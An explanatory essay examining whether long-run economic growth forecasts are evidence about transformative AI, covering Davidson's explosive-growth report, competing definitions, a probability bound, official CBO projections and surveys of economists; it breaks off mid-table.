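# Economic growth forecasts as evidence about transformative AI

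## What transformative AI and explosive growth mean

Transformative AI (TAI) is future artificial intelligence whose effects on the world would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Some forecasters define it more specifically as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now. Under that definition, a forecast of economic growth is also a forecast about AI. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson (2021) argued that TAI this century would be ruled out if economic extrapolation gave strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100.

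The question mattered because Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated the chance of TAI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, which was high for what he called an "extraordinary claim". Growth forecasts looked like an independent check on her estimates because economists had made the forecasts for other purposes, such as modelling climate change.

Open Philanthropy's grants also depended on when TAI might arrive. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) announced that the organisation would make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, partly because he saw at least a 10% chance of TAI within twenty years. Cotra later told Daniel Filan (2021), in the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that if her research had turned up no plausible story for TAI within thirty years, the organisation would have leaned towards work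 that takes longer to have an effect, such as programmes for high-school students, and talked a lot less about AI.

Davidson concluded that economics gives no good reason to dismiss TAI this century. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), a companion post for lay readers, he put at least 10% on AI making the world economy grow ten times faster by 2100. He also put at least 25% on growth slowing by then to the point where the world economy doubles only about every fifty years. Cotra had shortened her timeline to 2040 by 2022, as Scott Alexander recounts in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and he puts most current guesses for human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. If anything, AI forecasts now conflict more sharply with ordinary growth forecasts than they did when Davidson wrote.

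### How economists measure growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. Gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the whole world. Growth here means growth after inflation. As Davidson explains, GWP also equals world population times average income, because money spent on goods and services becomes someone's income. So GWP can double because population doubles or because average income doubles. When both grow, GWP grows at roughly the sum of their rates. If population grows 1% a year and average income grows 2%, GWP grows about 3%.

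Forecasters often split world economic growth into three parts. The first is growth in income per person at the frontier, meaning the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest incomes (in practice, usually the United States). The second is catch-up growth, which happens as poorer countries adopt methods that richer ones already use. The third is population growth. The distinction matters for AI because catch-up and population growth can raise or lower world growth for decades without any change in what the best available technology can do.

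Total factor productivity (TFP) comes closer to measuring technology itself. A country's output can rise because it has more workers, because it has more capital (machines, buildings, computers), or because the same workers and capital produce more than before. TFP growth is that last part, and economists get it by subtraction:

TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth

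Here α is capital's share of national income, often about one third. Suppose output grows 3%, capital 3% and labour 1%. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of output growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves 1.3 points of TFP growth. Because TFP is calculated as a remainder, it also includes any errors in measuring the other quantities. A forecast of how much AI will add to TFP differs from a forecast of how much it will add to GDP, because new technology usually attracts investment, which also raises output.

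Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in output, which are easier to see as doubling times. At an annual growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer.

| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Output after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 2,300 years | 1.003 |
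| 0.3% | about 230 years | 1.03 |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

The bottom row is what Davidson calls explosive growth, meaning that GWP grows by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu use a stricter definition, which requires GWP in some year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Under this definition, merely recovering from a collapse doesn't count. If a war or a pandemic halved world output and the economy then grew by 40% in a year, GWP would have grown by more than 30% but would still be well below its old peak.

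Davidson uses two comparisons to show what living through explosive growth would be like. Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes. At ten times the speed, this would have taken seven years. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000 and gave thirty minutes of talk after a ten-hour charge. By 2021, some 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the speed, that change would have taken about four years. Explosive growth would not require every field to speed up by the same factor. Fundamental physics could continue at today's pace as long as other sectors made up the difference. The term also does not imply that the result would be good for anyone.

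### Two records that point in different directions

Income per person at the frontier has grown at about 2% a year for roughly 150 years. American GDP per person since 1870 lies close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so its growth rate has been nearly constant, with the Depression of the 1930s as the only real exception. Growth in England and Western Europe has been less steady. The American series shows no sign of acceleration, and Davidson notes that recent data, if anything, suggest a slowdown. Extending the 2% trend to 2100, with a little added for population and catch-up growth, gives world growth of around 2 to 3% a year. Davidson calls such forecasts the "standard story", and he includes in it both a marked slowdown and a rise to, say, 4%. Most people expect something similar. In a later interview with Rob Wiblin, Cotra said that a mainstream economist or a passer-by would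 picture 2050 with slightly more people, somewhat better technology and slightly better medicine.

Growth in gross world product (GWP) sped up over the preceding millennia. Ten thousand years ago, GWP took about 3,000 years to double. In the long-run series that Davidson uses, assembled by his colleague David Roodman, annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Naively extending that pattern gives a third tenfold rise, to 30%, within decades.

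The recent record, which shows steady growth, is more reliable than the long one, which shows acceleration. Statisticians have measured the last 150 years, while scholars have pieced together the earlier figures from fragments, and Davidson concedes that growth may have been roughly constant between 5000 BCE and 1500. Growth also seems to have slowed for a thousand years after 1 CE, perhaps because of Rome's decline, before it picked up again. Since growth has recovered from a long slowdown before, 120 years of steady growth don't settle whether it will accelerate again, but the episode is no evidence that another acceleration is due. Davidson gives the standard story more weight for the near future, where the better, recent data matter most, and gives the long record more weight further out. Growth theorists have models that account for both records, and much of the dispute about AI is over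 what those models imply.

### Definitions of transformative AI

The oldest definition contains no growth rate. For Karnofsky, an AI counts as transformative if it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He admitted that this leaves a great deal to judgement and added a more detailed version, which an AI satisfies by fitting any one of three descriptions:

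- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

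Karnofsky pointed out that neither definition strictly implies the other. The second, for instance, concerns what an AI can do, and an AI could have that ability long before the world changed much.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser argued that change "comparable to the industrial revolution" is bigger than most readers assume, because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had led people to imagine something far smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than the changes that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone objected in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that it is still far from obvious what change on that scale would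 consist of.

Definitions of transformative AI also differ on whether the transition must be fast. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) credits Karnofsky with the same comparison but adds that the transition happens "over a much shorter time period", a condition absent from his 2016 wording. This condition matters for growth forecasts because a transformation as deep as the industrial revolution need not raise annual growth above its present rate if it takes two centuries.

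Davidson reports Cotra's definition of transformative AI (TAI) as "AI which drives Gross World Product (GWP) to grow at ~20-30% per year". In her draft report, Cotra reasoned that the industrial revolution had raised world growth tenfold, from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850, and that a similar factor applied to today's 2 to 3% gives 20 to 30%. The analogy is loose. The starting figure is uncertain (Roodman's series, as noted, has growth passing 0.3% around 1400), and the ratio changes with it. In percentage points, the industrial revolution added about one point by Cotra's own figures, while her definition of TAI requires roughly another twenty.

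Cotra's exact wording, which Daniel Kokotajlo quotes in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), also includes a condition that the short version drops. It defines TAI as "software which causes a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world ...", assuming that people use it wherever doing so would be economically profitable. The definition therefore concerns how an AI would affect growth if it were used this widely. If regulators kept such software out of most workplaces and measured growth stayed at 3%, it would still be TAI in Cotra's sense. Kokotajlo thought her definition was much better than the rival practice of dating TAI to the first year in which GWP doubles (100% growth).

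The condition also helps in reading Cotra's probabilities. She told Filan that she had estimated when the computation to train a transformative model would become affordable, and she used that date as a stand-in for the arrival of TAI. She assumed that a "virtual human", a system that can do a remote worker's job about as well and as cheaply, would be enough to bring the acceleration. Her 80% by 2100 is therefore mainly a claim about computing and machine learning, and it assumes the economic effect. Davidson's figure of at least 10% is a lower bound on the probability that explosive growth actually happens. He got it by multiplying two rough minimums, a 30% chance that human-level AI arrives early enough and a one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows if it does. Because the two colleagues estimated different things, their numbers don't contradict each other.

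Filan suggested to Cotra that defining transformative AI by its impact leaves open what the software is or does. She agreed that the definition lacks concreteness but defended it because it lets people discuss the consequences without first settling whether the AI is one program or many, or whether it has feelings. Others have defined transformative AI by its abilities. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek (2023), considers systems that can automate essentially all work, and then examines how they would affect growth. Karnofsky's later phrase, in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, was "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", which also doesn't specify a growth rate.

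An AI can therefore be transformative under one definition but not another. For example, a surveillance system might read every message and watch every street so cheaply that a few governments could detect and permanently stop all organised opposition. If historians ranked the result with the industrial revolution, the system would meet Karnofsky's third description. It would not be TAI under either version of Cotra's definition, because surveillance would not make factories or laboratories ten times more productive, however widely governments used it. World output could keep growing at 3% a year until 2100, as in the standard story, even though the AI had greatly changed the world.

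## The argument from slow growth to no transformative AI

Davidson's claim that 3% growth until 2100 would rule out TAI rests on a short argument:

1. TAI is AI that makes the world economy grow by 20 to 30% a year.
2. The world economy will grow by about 3% a year until 2100.
3. So no AI will make the world economy grow by 20 to 30% a year before 2100.
4. So there will be no TAI before 2100.

The step from slow growth to no TAI can express different claims:

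- By definition: without fast growth, nothing counts as TAI, whatever AI can do.
- As evidence: slow growth is likelier in a world without TAI than in a world with it, so slow growth makes TAI less probable.
- As cause: slow growth leaves less money for chips, data centres and researchers, so TAI comes later or never.

Unlike the other claims, the causal claim depends on differences between low growth rates. Under the growth definition, it doesn't matter whether the economy grows by 1% or 3% a year, because both are far below 20%. It matters a lot to anyone funding AI research, because after fifty years an economy growing at 3% is more than four times its starting size, while one growing at 1% is about 1.6 times. The causal claim also needs only a premise about how AI research is funded, not one about how AI affects the economy.

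### What the definition settles

If TAI means AI that brings 20% growth, and growth never reaches 20%, then by definition there has been no TAI. But this doesn't rule out very capable AI. Suppose that by 2070 software can do every job a remote worker does, while the world economy grows by 4% a year. Under the growth definition there would be no TAI, but the software would still exist, and so would its effects on jobs, armies and elections. A reader who concludes from the argument that such software won't arrive has switched to a different definition of TAI.

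Very capable AI could fall short of the threshold even in a world where it does all the work. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection of published forecasts, includes simulations by Korinek and Suh (2024) in which AI automates everything within twenty years. Growth rises about tenfold, to 18% a year, and wages fall by about 85%. Strictly applied, the 20% threshold would exclude an AI that had taken over all human work. An economist could fairly reply that 18% is close enough, but then the threshold is only a convention. (There is also a small gap between the definitions of TAI and of explosive growth. Explosive growth starts at 30%, so a century without it could still include years of 25% growth, which would meet the growth definition of TAI.)

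The argument fails under the full definition in Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). That definition assumes the software is used everywhere it would be profitable, which makes premise 1 wrong. Slow growth could mean that nobody has built such software, that few firms use it yet, or that it is too new to have affected output.

To conclude "no TAI", the argument must also assume that people would use the software wherever it was profitable, and soon enough for the effect to show in growth. That assumption may well be true. Davidson expects "huge incentives" to remove whatever holds growth back, and he thinks it would be enough for one country to do this. But the assumption is about regulation and business, and a forecast of 3% growth doesn't support it.

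### How strongly slow growth counts against TAI

To treat slow growth as evidence about TAI, we need to define TAI without reference to growth rates. Let T mean that, by some date, AI arrives that can do nearly all human work or has effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Let G mean that explosive growth happens by some date. P(T) and P(G) are their probabilities, and P(G|T) is the probability of explosive growth given that TAI arrives.

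Explosive growth could happen with TAI or without it, so

P(G) = P(G|T) × P(T) + P(G|not T) × P(not T)

The last term can't be negative. Dropping it gives

P(G) ≥ P(G|T) × P(T)

and dividing both sides by P(G|T) puts a ceiling on the probability of TAI:

P(T) ≤ P(G) / P(G|T)

The table shows this ceiling for someone who gives explosive growth a 1% chance, and for someone who gives it 10%.

| Chance that TAI, if it arrives, brings explosive growth | Highest possible chance of TAI if explosive growth has a 1% chance | Highest possible chance of TAI if explosive growth has a 10% chance |
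|---|---|---|
| 1 (certain) | 1% | 10% |
| 1/3 | 3% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 20% | no limit |

The top row repeats the argument by definition. Defining TAI by its growth rate sets P(G|T) to 1, so TAI can't be more likely than explosive growth. Under Cotra's full wording, P(G|T) is lower because people might not use the software widely enough or soon enough. Under a definition based on abilities, it is lower still because the AI might not raise growth to 30% even if it were used everywhere. A 1% chance of explosive growth can therefore limit the chance of TAI to 1% or allow it to be as high as 20%, depending on the definition.

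So the argument is only as strong as the case for a high P(G|T). Trammell and Korinek give one reason to think the value is high, which is that automating all production "robustly" and dramatically raises growth in the models they review. But growth could rise dramatically without reaching 30%, and an AI could transform the world without automating all production. Economists who think the value is low mainly cite tasks that AI can't speed up and laws against using it.

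The ceiling is exact only if explosive growth is impossible without TAI. Davidson gives explosive growth a 2% chance in a century without AI that could replace workers, and he thinks 5 to 10% could also be reasonable. Computer emulations of human brains or radical biotechnology might cause it, or something nobody has thought of, just as economists in 1600 could hardly have imagined the industrial revolution. P(G), the overall probability of explosive growth, is a weighted average of its probabilities with and without TAI. So anyone who accepts the 2%, and thinks TAI would make explosive growth more likely, can't consistently give explosive growth only a 1% chance.

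The ceiling applies to what someone believes in advance. Learning that explosive growth did not happen is a different calculation. Suppose that someone gives TAI by 2100 a 50% chance and thinks explosive growth impossible without it. Picture a hundred possible worlds, fifty of them with TAI. If P(G|T) is 1/3, about 17 of those fifty have explosive growth. Once 2100 has come and gone without it, we know that we live in one of the other 83. TAI has arrived in about 33 of these, so its probability has fallen from 50% to 40%. If P(G|T) is 0.95, only 2.5 of the 52.5 slow-growing worlds contain TAI, and the probability falls to about 5%. In general, when explosive growth can't happen without TAI,

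P(T|not G) = P(T) × (1 − P(G|T)) / (1 − P(T) × P(G|T))

People who agreed beforehand about the chance of TAI could therefore see the same century of slow growth and reach opposite conclusions about whether TAI had probably arrived. In practice, they would also look at the AI itself and learn far more from it than from the growth figures. The calculation shows how much they would learn from the growth figures alone.

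### Why the dates matter

Both T and G need a date. Software finished in 2095 might not speed up world economic growth before 2100, so slow growth until then would be poor evidence that nobody had built it. Davidson allowed for this delay by estimating the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by 2080 rather than 2100. In the growth models he studied, growth could take a few decades to reach 30% a year even after robots could replace every worker. He thought allowing decades was cautious and expected the real delay to be years.

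For the same reason, slow growth over a short period is weak evidence about a later one. Suppose someone gives TAI a 5% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2060, and thinks that TAI by 2030 would have a one-in-three chance of bringing explosive growth by then. If growth stays slow until 2030, the 50% falls only to 49%. Even if that one-in-three chance were 95%, the 50% would fall only to about 47.5%. The drop is small because most of the probability of TAI by 2060 comes from the years after 2030, and slow growth in the 2020s barely changes that part.

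Slow growth could lower the probability of TAI more for someone who expects it very soon. Suppose they give a 90% chance to TAI by 2030 and, if it arrives, a 95% chance to explosive growth by the same date. Slow growth until 2030 would then lower their probability that TAI had arrived to 31%. If P(G|T) were 1/3 instead, it would fall only to 86%. Slow growth in the next few years would therefore count heavily against the views of people who expect both TAI and its economic effects within those years, but hardly at all against the views of anyone who expects the effects to take longer.

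The economist William Nordhaus tested American data for signs of approaching explosive growth and mostly found none. His results lowered Davidson's probability of explosive growth by 2040 but did not significantly change his probability for 2050 to 2100.

### Why a forecast differs from an observation

So far we have treated slow growth itself as the evidence, but for the years up to 2100 we have only forecasts of it. Unlike observed growth, which reflects AI's actual effect on the economy, a forecast reflects what the forecaster thinks AI will do.

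An economist might give TAI a 2% chance this century, think it would have an even chance of bringing explosive growth, and believe explosive growth is impossible without it. Her forecast would then give explosive growth a 1% chance. A reader who shares her view of AI's economic effects might apply the inequality to her forecast, divide 1% by one half, and conclude that TAI has at most a 2% chance. But this only recovers her original opinion about AI, which the reader could have learned by asking her. That opinion is informative if she has studied AI closely, but if she has barely thought about it, the reader is treating a guess as economic evidence.

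Forecasts of AI's effect on growth depend on assumptions about AI, which are often stated openly. In one forecast from *Forecasts of AI growth extended*, AI makes people who do cognitive work 30% more productive, and these people earn about 60% of all wages. Multiplying the two gives 18% more output after ten years. The forecast also adds one percentage point to annual growth, because the same workers would innovate faster. Korinek and Suh's simulations, with everything automated within twenty years, give growth of 18% a year. The first 18% is a gain spread over a decade, while the second is a gain every year, and much of that difference comes from what each assumes about AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper hosted by the AI company Anthropic, presents its model as a way to compare economic futures "under different expectations about AI". Such models help people work out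 what their expectations of AI imply for growth, but can't be used to find out which expectations are right.

A growth forecast is further evidence about AI only if it rests on something other than the forecaster's opinion of AI. The best candidate is the historical record. Income per person in the United States kept growing at about 2% a year as electricity, cars and computers spread. Somebody who knew nothing about AI could conclude from this that even very important new technologies seldom change the growth rate at the frontier. This is a reason to doubt that TAI will arrive and bring explosive growth.

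However, the record doesn't show which half of that combination to doubt. One reader may decide that TAI is unlikely, and another that TAI would change almost everything without changing the growth rate, as electricity did. Other evidence may be about growth alone. A forecaster who knows how long it takes to open a mine or build a power line may have good reason to think that no technology could make the world economy grow by 30% a year. This would lower P(G|T), and therefore P(G), but it wouldn't be a reason to lower P(T). A growth forecast can thus be well founded and independent of anyone's opinion of AI, and still not be evidence that AI will remain weak.

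### Running the inference backwards

The inequality also constrains people who are confident about AI. Anyone who gives TAI by 2100 a 50% chance, and thinks it would have a one-in-three chance of bringing explosive growth by then, must give explosive growth at least about 17% (one half times one third). With Cotra's 80% for TAI by 2100 and the same one-in-three chance, the minimum is about 27%. People with these views can't also accept a forecast that gives explosive growth a 1% chance.

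In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and explosive growth, one participant gives about an 80% chance that AI will match humans in both generality and capability this century. To agree that explosive growth has only a 1% chance, this participant would need to put P(G|T), the probability of explosive growth given such AI, no higher than 1.25%. Believing that AI will almost certainly match human abilities and almost certainly not bring explosive growth is possible, but it requires great confidence about the economics, which an ordinary growth forecast doesn't provide.

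When someone's beliefs about AI and about growth conflict in this way, the mathematics doesn't determine which to change. Someone who trusts the evidence about AI will raise the growth forecast, and someone who trusts the record of steady growth will lower the chance of TAI or the chance that it speeds up growth. In his review of Davidson's report, the economist Benjamin Jones praised its balance but thought it gave 30% growth by 2100 a substantially higher probability than his own intuitions suggested. That intuition is about P(G), and it could reflect doubt that TAI will arrive or doubt that the growth will follow.

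### Davidson's own probabilities

Davidson reached his own growth forecast by starting from AI. His figure of at least 10% is based on rough minimums, and his best guesses, which he gives in an appendix, are higher.

| Step | Minimum, from his conclusion | Best guess, from his appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time | over 30% | about 45% (by 2080) |
| Explosive growth, if such AI arrives | over one third | about 60% |
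| Explosive growth, if it does not | left out | 2% |
| Explosive growth by 2100 | over 10% | about 30% |

The 45% is for a "virtual worker", an AI that can do any task a top human professional could do remotely. Davidson gave 70% of the weight to Cotra's method, but he interpreted its results more cautiously than she did, using about 50% instead of her best guess of 70%. He divided the rest about equally between surveys of experts, which suggested about 45%, and his own earlier estimate of about 15% from historical analogies.

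To reach the 60%, he first put the chance that such AI would tend to produce explosive growth at 80%, mostly because the growth theories he trusted implied it. He then cut this by a quarter to allow for unforeseen obstacles, a subject on which he had done "very little research". If he had chosen the final figure directly, he would have said 75%. His best guesses combine to give 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.02, or about 28%, which he rounded to 30%. He warned that on another day he might have said anything from 15% to 60%.

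The 30% is therefore an unconditional probability, which already includes the chance that the AI never arrives. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, the later review by Erdil and Besiroglu, describes it as "conditional on the development of sufficiently advanced AI systems". Davidson's text doesn't support that reading, since he attaches no such condition to the 30% in his list of probabilities, and his conditional figure is 60%. The mix-up may come from his conclusion, which gives a conditional probability of at least one third. Anyone who treated the 30% as conditional and multiplied it by the 45% chance of a virtual worker would get less than 14% for explosive growth, about half of what Davidson believed. Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate, odds that are "about even", is for widespread automation and explosive growth both happening this century, so it should be compared with Davidson's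 30% rather than his 60%.

His best guesses also imply that if explosive growth had not happened by 2100, the probability that somebody had built a virtual worker by 2080 would fall from 45% to 25%. That is a large drop, but it still leaves a substantial chance that the AI had arrived.

Davidson concluded that projecting gross world product is "closely entangled" with forecasting advanced AI. For the rest of the century, he gave a probability of about 40% to growth slowing below 1.5% a year, about 30% to explosive growth, and only about 25% to growth of roughly today's kind, between 1.5% and 5% a year. Most of the remainder went to growth above 5% but short of explosive. He mostly expected a slowdown without advanced AI, because slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers, but he thought explosive growth was the most likely outcome with it. A forecast of 3% a year until 2100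 would therefore fall between the two outcomes he considered most probable, and he could not have chosen between those two without a view on AI.

The entanglement is a consequence of his 60%. Another economist might put P(G|T) at 0.05 and think explosive growth impossible without TAI. Raising the chance of TAI from 10% to 90% would then raise this economist's chance of explosive growth only from 0.5% to 4.5%. This economist could forecast growth almost without considering AI, but for the same reason the forecast would be almost no evidence about whether TAI was coming.

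## What growth forecasts assume about AI

Economists forecast long-run growth using economic models, statistical models and surveys of experts. Few of these forecasts include an estimate of what AI will be able to do. The most detailed recent survey includes one, but its growth forecasts barely depend on it.

### Economic models

Davidson reviewed a number of papers that project GWP to 2100 and found that most use similar models. The forecaster chooses a rate of technological progress, usually a constant one, and takes the future number of workers from elsewhere, often the United Nations' population projections. The model then calculates how much capital people will accumulate. Each extra machine adds less to output than the one before, so capital can't sustain growth by itself, and long-run growth in income per person depends only on the rate of progress the forecaster chose. Economists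 call these exogenous growth models because the source of growth lies outside the model.

If a forecaster sets growth in income per person at 2% a year, and the UN expects population growth to fall from 0.5% to zero, the forecast for world growth falls from about 2.5% to 2%. This calculation has no separate term for AI. A forecaster who bases the 2% on twentieth-century growth is assuming that AI will raise growth no more than that century's inventions did.

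A structural break is a lasting change in how an economy grows, after which past trends no longer predict growth. An exogenous model can include one only if the forecaster adds it, for example by raising the assumed rate of progress from 2050 onwards. The forecaster then has to choose the timing and size of the break without any help from the model.

### Statistical models

The econometricians Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson used a more flexible method. They fitted a statistical model to income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017, and simulated growth over the following century. Such a model estimates from the data how much growth rates drift and how long the changes last, then generates many possible futures with similar drift. These futures can include long slumps, booms and structural breaks (lasting shifts in growth), but only on roughly the scale seen since 1900.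 Frontier growth did not speed up tenfold in those years, so a tenfold acceleration would be extremely rare among the simulated futures, however fast AI was improving when the simulations were run.

A statistical model fitted to a longer record can give the opposite forecast. David Roodman fitted one to his long-run series for world output. Davidson reports that its median date for the start of explosive growth was 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. This model contains no AI either. The acceleration comes from an assumption that more output leads to more people, who then have more ideas. Davidson doesn't trust the model for the period since about 1880, when birth rates in richer countries began to fall even as incomes rose.

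### Official projections

Government forecasters have begun to include a small effect from AI. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes economic projections for the US Congress. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), which CBO published in February, projects that American output will grow by 2.2% in 2026 and then by an average of 1.8% a year until 2036. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, this includes 0.1 percentage points a year of extra productivity growth from AI. After ten years, that would make output about 1% larger than otherwise. CBO expects other forces to offset the gain, including slow growth in the labour supply as the population ages.

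In a passage quoted by the business news site Quartz, CBO attributes the expected gains to wide adoption of the generative AI applications "currently in production", so its 0.1-point allowance for AI is mainly an estimate of how much firms will gain from software that already exists. CBO expects productivity growth to slow after 2030, which is one reason its estimate of the economy's potential growth falls from 2.1% a year in 2026–2030 to 1.8% in 2031–2036. A forecaster who expected AI to do most human work by the mid-2030s would be unlikely to predict this slowdown. After July 2026, CBO still used the February projections as its baseline when it estimated the budgetary effects of new trade policy in CBO's *Outlook for the Budget and the Economy*.

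CBO has also published alternative projections. In one, which The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) connects with AI, annual productivity growth is half a percentage point higher, and federal debt in 2055 is 113% of GDP instead of 156%. That increase in growth is still far smaller than the 20 points or more that the growth definition of TAI requires. Columbia Gorge News reported in July 2026 that Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, would include a bigger boost than 0.1 points in his own forecast, though he added, "I don't think anybody can know".

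Other institutions expect similar growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares nine forecasts of American growth for 2025–2029, mostly from 2025 editions. Eight of them, including those of CBO, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lie between 1.9% and 2.1% a year, and the White House budget office's is 2.8%. For 2045–2049, the paper has only two projections, 1.3% from CBO and 1.6% from the OECD. These totals can't be used to work out how each forecaster treats AI. For example, AEI reports that the administration expects growth of 3.0% a year and CBO expects 1.8%, a gap twelve times the size of CBO's allowance for AI. A reader couldn't tell from those two numbers alone whether the forecasters disagreed about AI, tax cuts or immigration.

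Specialised studies state their assumptions about AI more openly, but many also treat its abilities as fixed. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, whose work Karger and colleagues review, started from a list of tasks that GPT-4, a model released in 2023, could perform with suitable supporting software, and estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth. OECD researchers estimated that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it. Daron Acemoglu's estimate for near-term adoption was only about 0.07 points a year of TFP growth, because he judged most of the exposed tasks to be of low value, not yet reliably automatable, or both. Such studies help estimate the economic effect of existing AI, but a low estimate doesn't imply that later AI will be weak.

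### The 2018 survey of experts

Surveys have an advantage over models because respondents can account for developments that have no precedent in the data. In 2018 the economists Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus published a survey of experts on growth to 2100 in *PNAS*. It was the most recent and comprehensive survey of its kind that Davidson could find in 2021. The experts received data on growth from 1900 to 2000 and answered a warm-up question about recent growth in American income per person. They then gave probability ranges for average growth per person up to 2100.

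The experts' mean estimate for the world was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Every expert was at least 90% sure that the average would stay below 5%, but each could still have given explosive growth a 9% chance. Davidson thought this unlikely because normal curves fitted the answers well, and such curves put the chance of explosive growth far below 1%. However, the experts never stated their views on outcomes with less than a 10% chance, and a curve that fits the middle of someone's beliefs may be badly wrong about the extremes.

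The experts' answers about average growth are also compatible with explosive growth late in the period. If income per person grew by 2% a year for 71 years and then by 30% a year for nine, the average over the eighty years would be only 4.8%. An expert could therefore be 90% sure of an average below 5% and still think that explosive growth might well begin in the 2090s. Probably none of the experts had anything like this in mind.

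Davidson accepted that the experts' views supported the standard story, but he gave three reasons for caution:

- Forecasting growth over many decades is hardly a specialism, and the experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average.
- The organisers showed them twentieth-century growth but not the acceleration over earlier millennia, and didn't mention advanced AI or any other mechanism that might cause explosive growth.
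- Nobody asked them about explosive growth or gave them a chance to comment on unlikely outcomes.

The survey's organisers didn't ask growth experts what they thought AI would be able to do, so the survey is poor evidence of their views on that question. An expert who thought AI would change little and one who hadn't considered it could both have answered 2.1%. The survey is still good evidence of what growth experts expected in 2018 when they looked at the twentieth century.

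### A survey that asked about AI

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts of the American economy from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at AI companies and 25 worked on AI policy. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey, and the experts were paid $100 an hour.

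The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter summary for general readers, calls the economists surveyed "leading economists". Most had relevant expertise, with 24 working on the economics of AI and 43 on growth and technological change, but only two came from the list of especially well-known economists. The researchers contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 121 of those who finished the survey met the criteria for inclusion. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, which changed the results little.

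Each respondent considered three scenarios for AI in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews like a good doctoral student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, run largely automated laboratories and drive a taxi anywhere a person can.
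- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, outperforms all freelance programmers and paralegals, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

AI counted as able to do something only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios described what AI could do and left open how widely people would use it. The rapid scenario therefore comes close to a definition of TAI based on ability, without assuming anything about growth. Respondents estimated each scenario's probability and forecast growth under it. They also gave an unconditional forecast, which accounts for everything they thought might happen.

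For the economists, the results were as follows. The probabilities are averages, and the growth rates are medians of the respondents' best guesses.

| AI scenario for 2030 | Probability | Growth per year, 2025–2029 | Growth per year, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Unconditional forecast | | 2.5% | 2.5% |

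The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress within about five years, yet their unconditional growth forecast was barely above the 2.4% average for 2021–2025. It was still higher than most official projections, especially for the 2040s. They also expected TFP growth to rise from about 1% a year to 1.2% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050. By 2050, the increase would be about as large as the one during the computer boom of the late 1990s.

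In the rapid scenario, the median economist's 80% interval for growth in 2045–2049 runs from 1.0% to 7.0%. Karger and colleagues set its ends at the median of the economists' 10th percentiles and the median of their 90th percentiles, so it describes a typical economist's uncertainty rather than the spread of best guesses across economists. A typical economist gave no more than about a 10% chance to growth above 7%, even fifteen years after AI had surpassed people at most tasks.

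The other groups also expected growth well below the explosive range:

| Group | Probability of the rapid scenario | Growth in the rapid scenario, 2045–2049 | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
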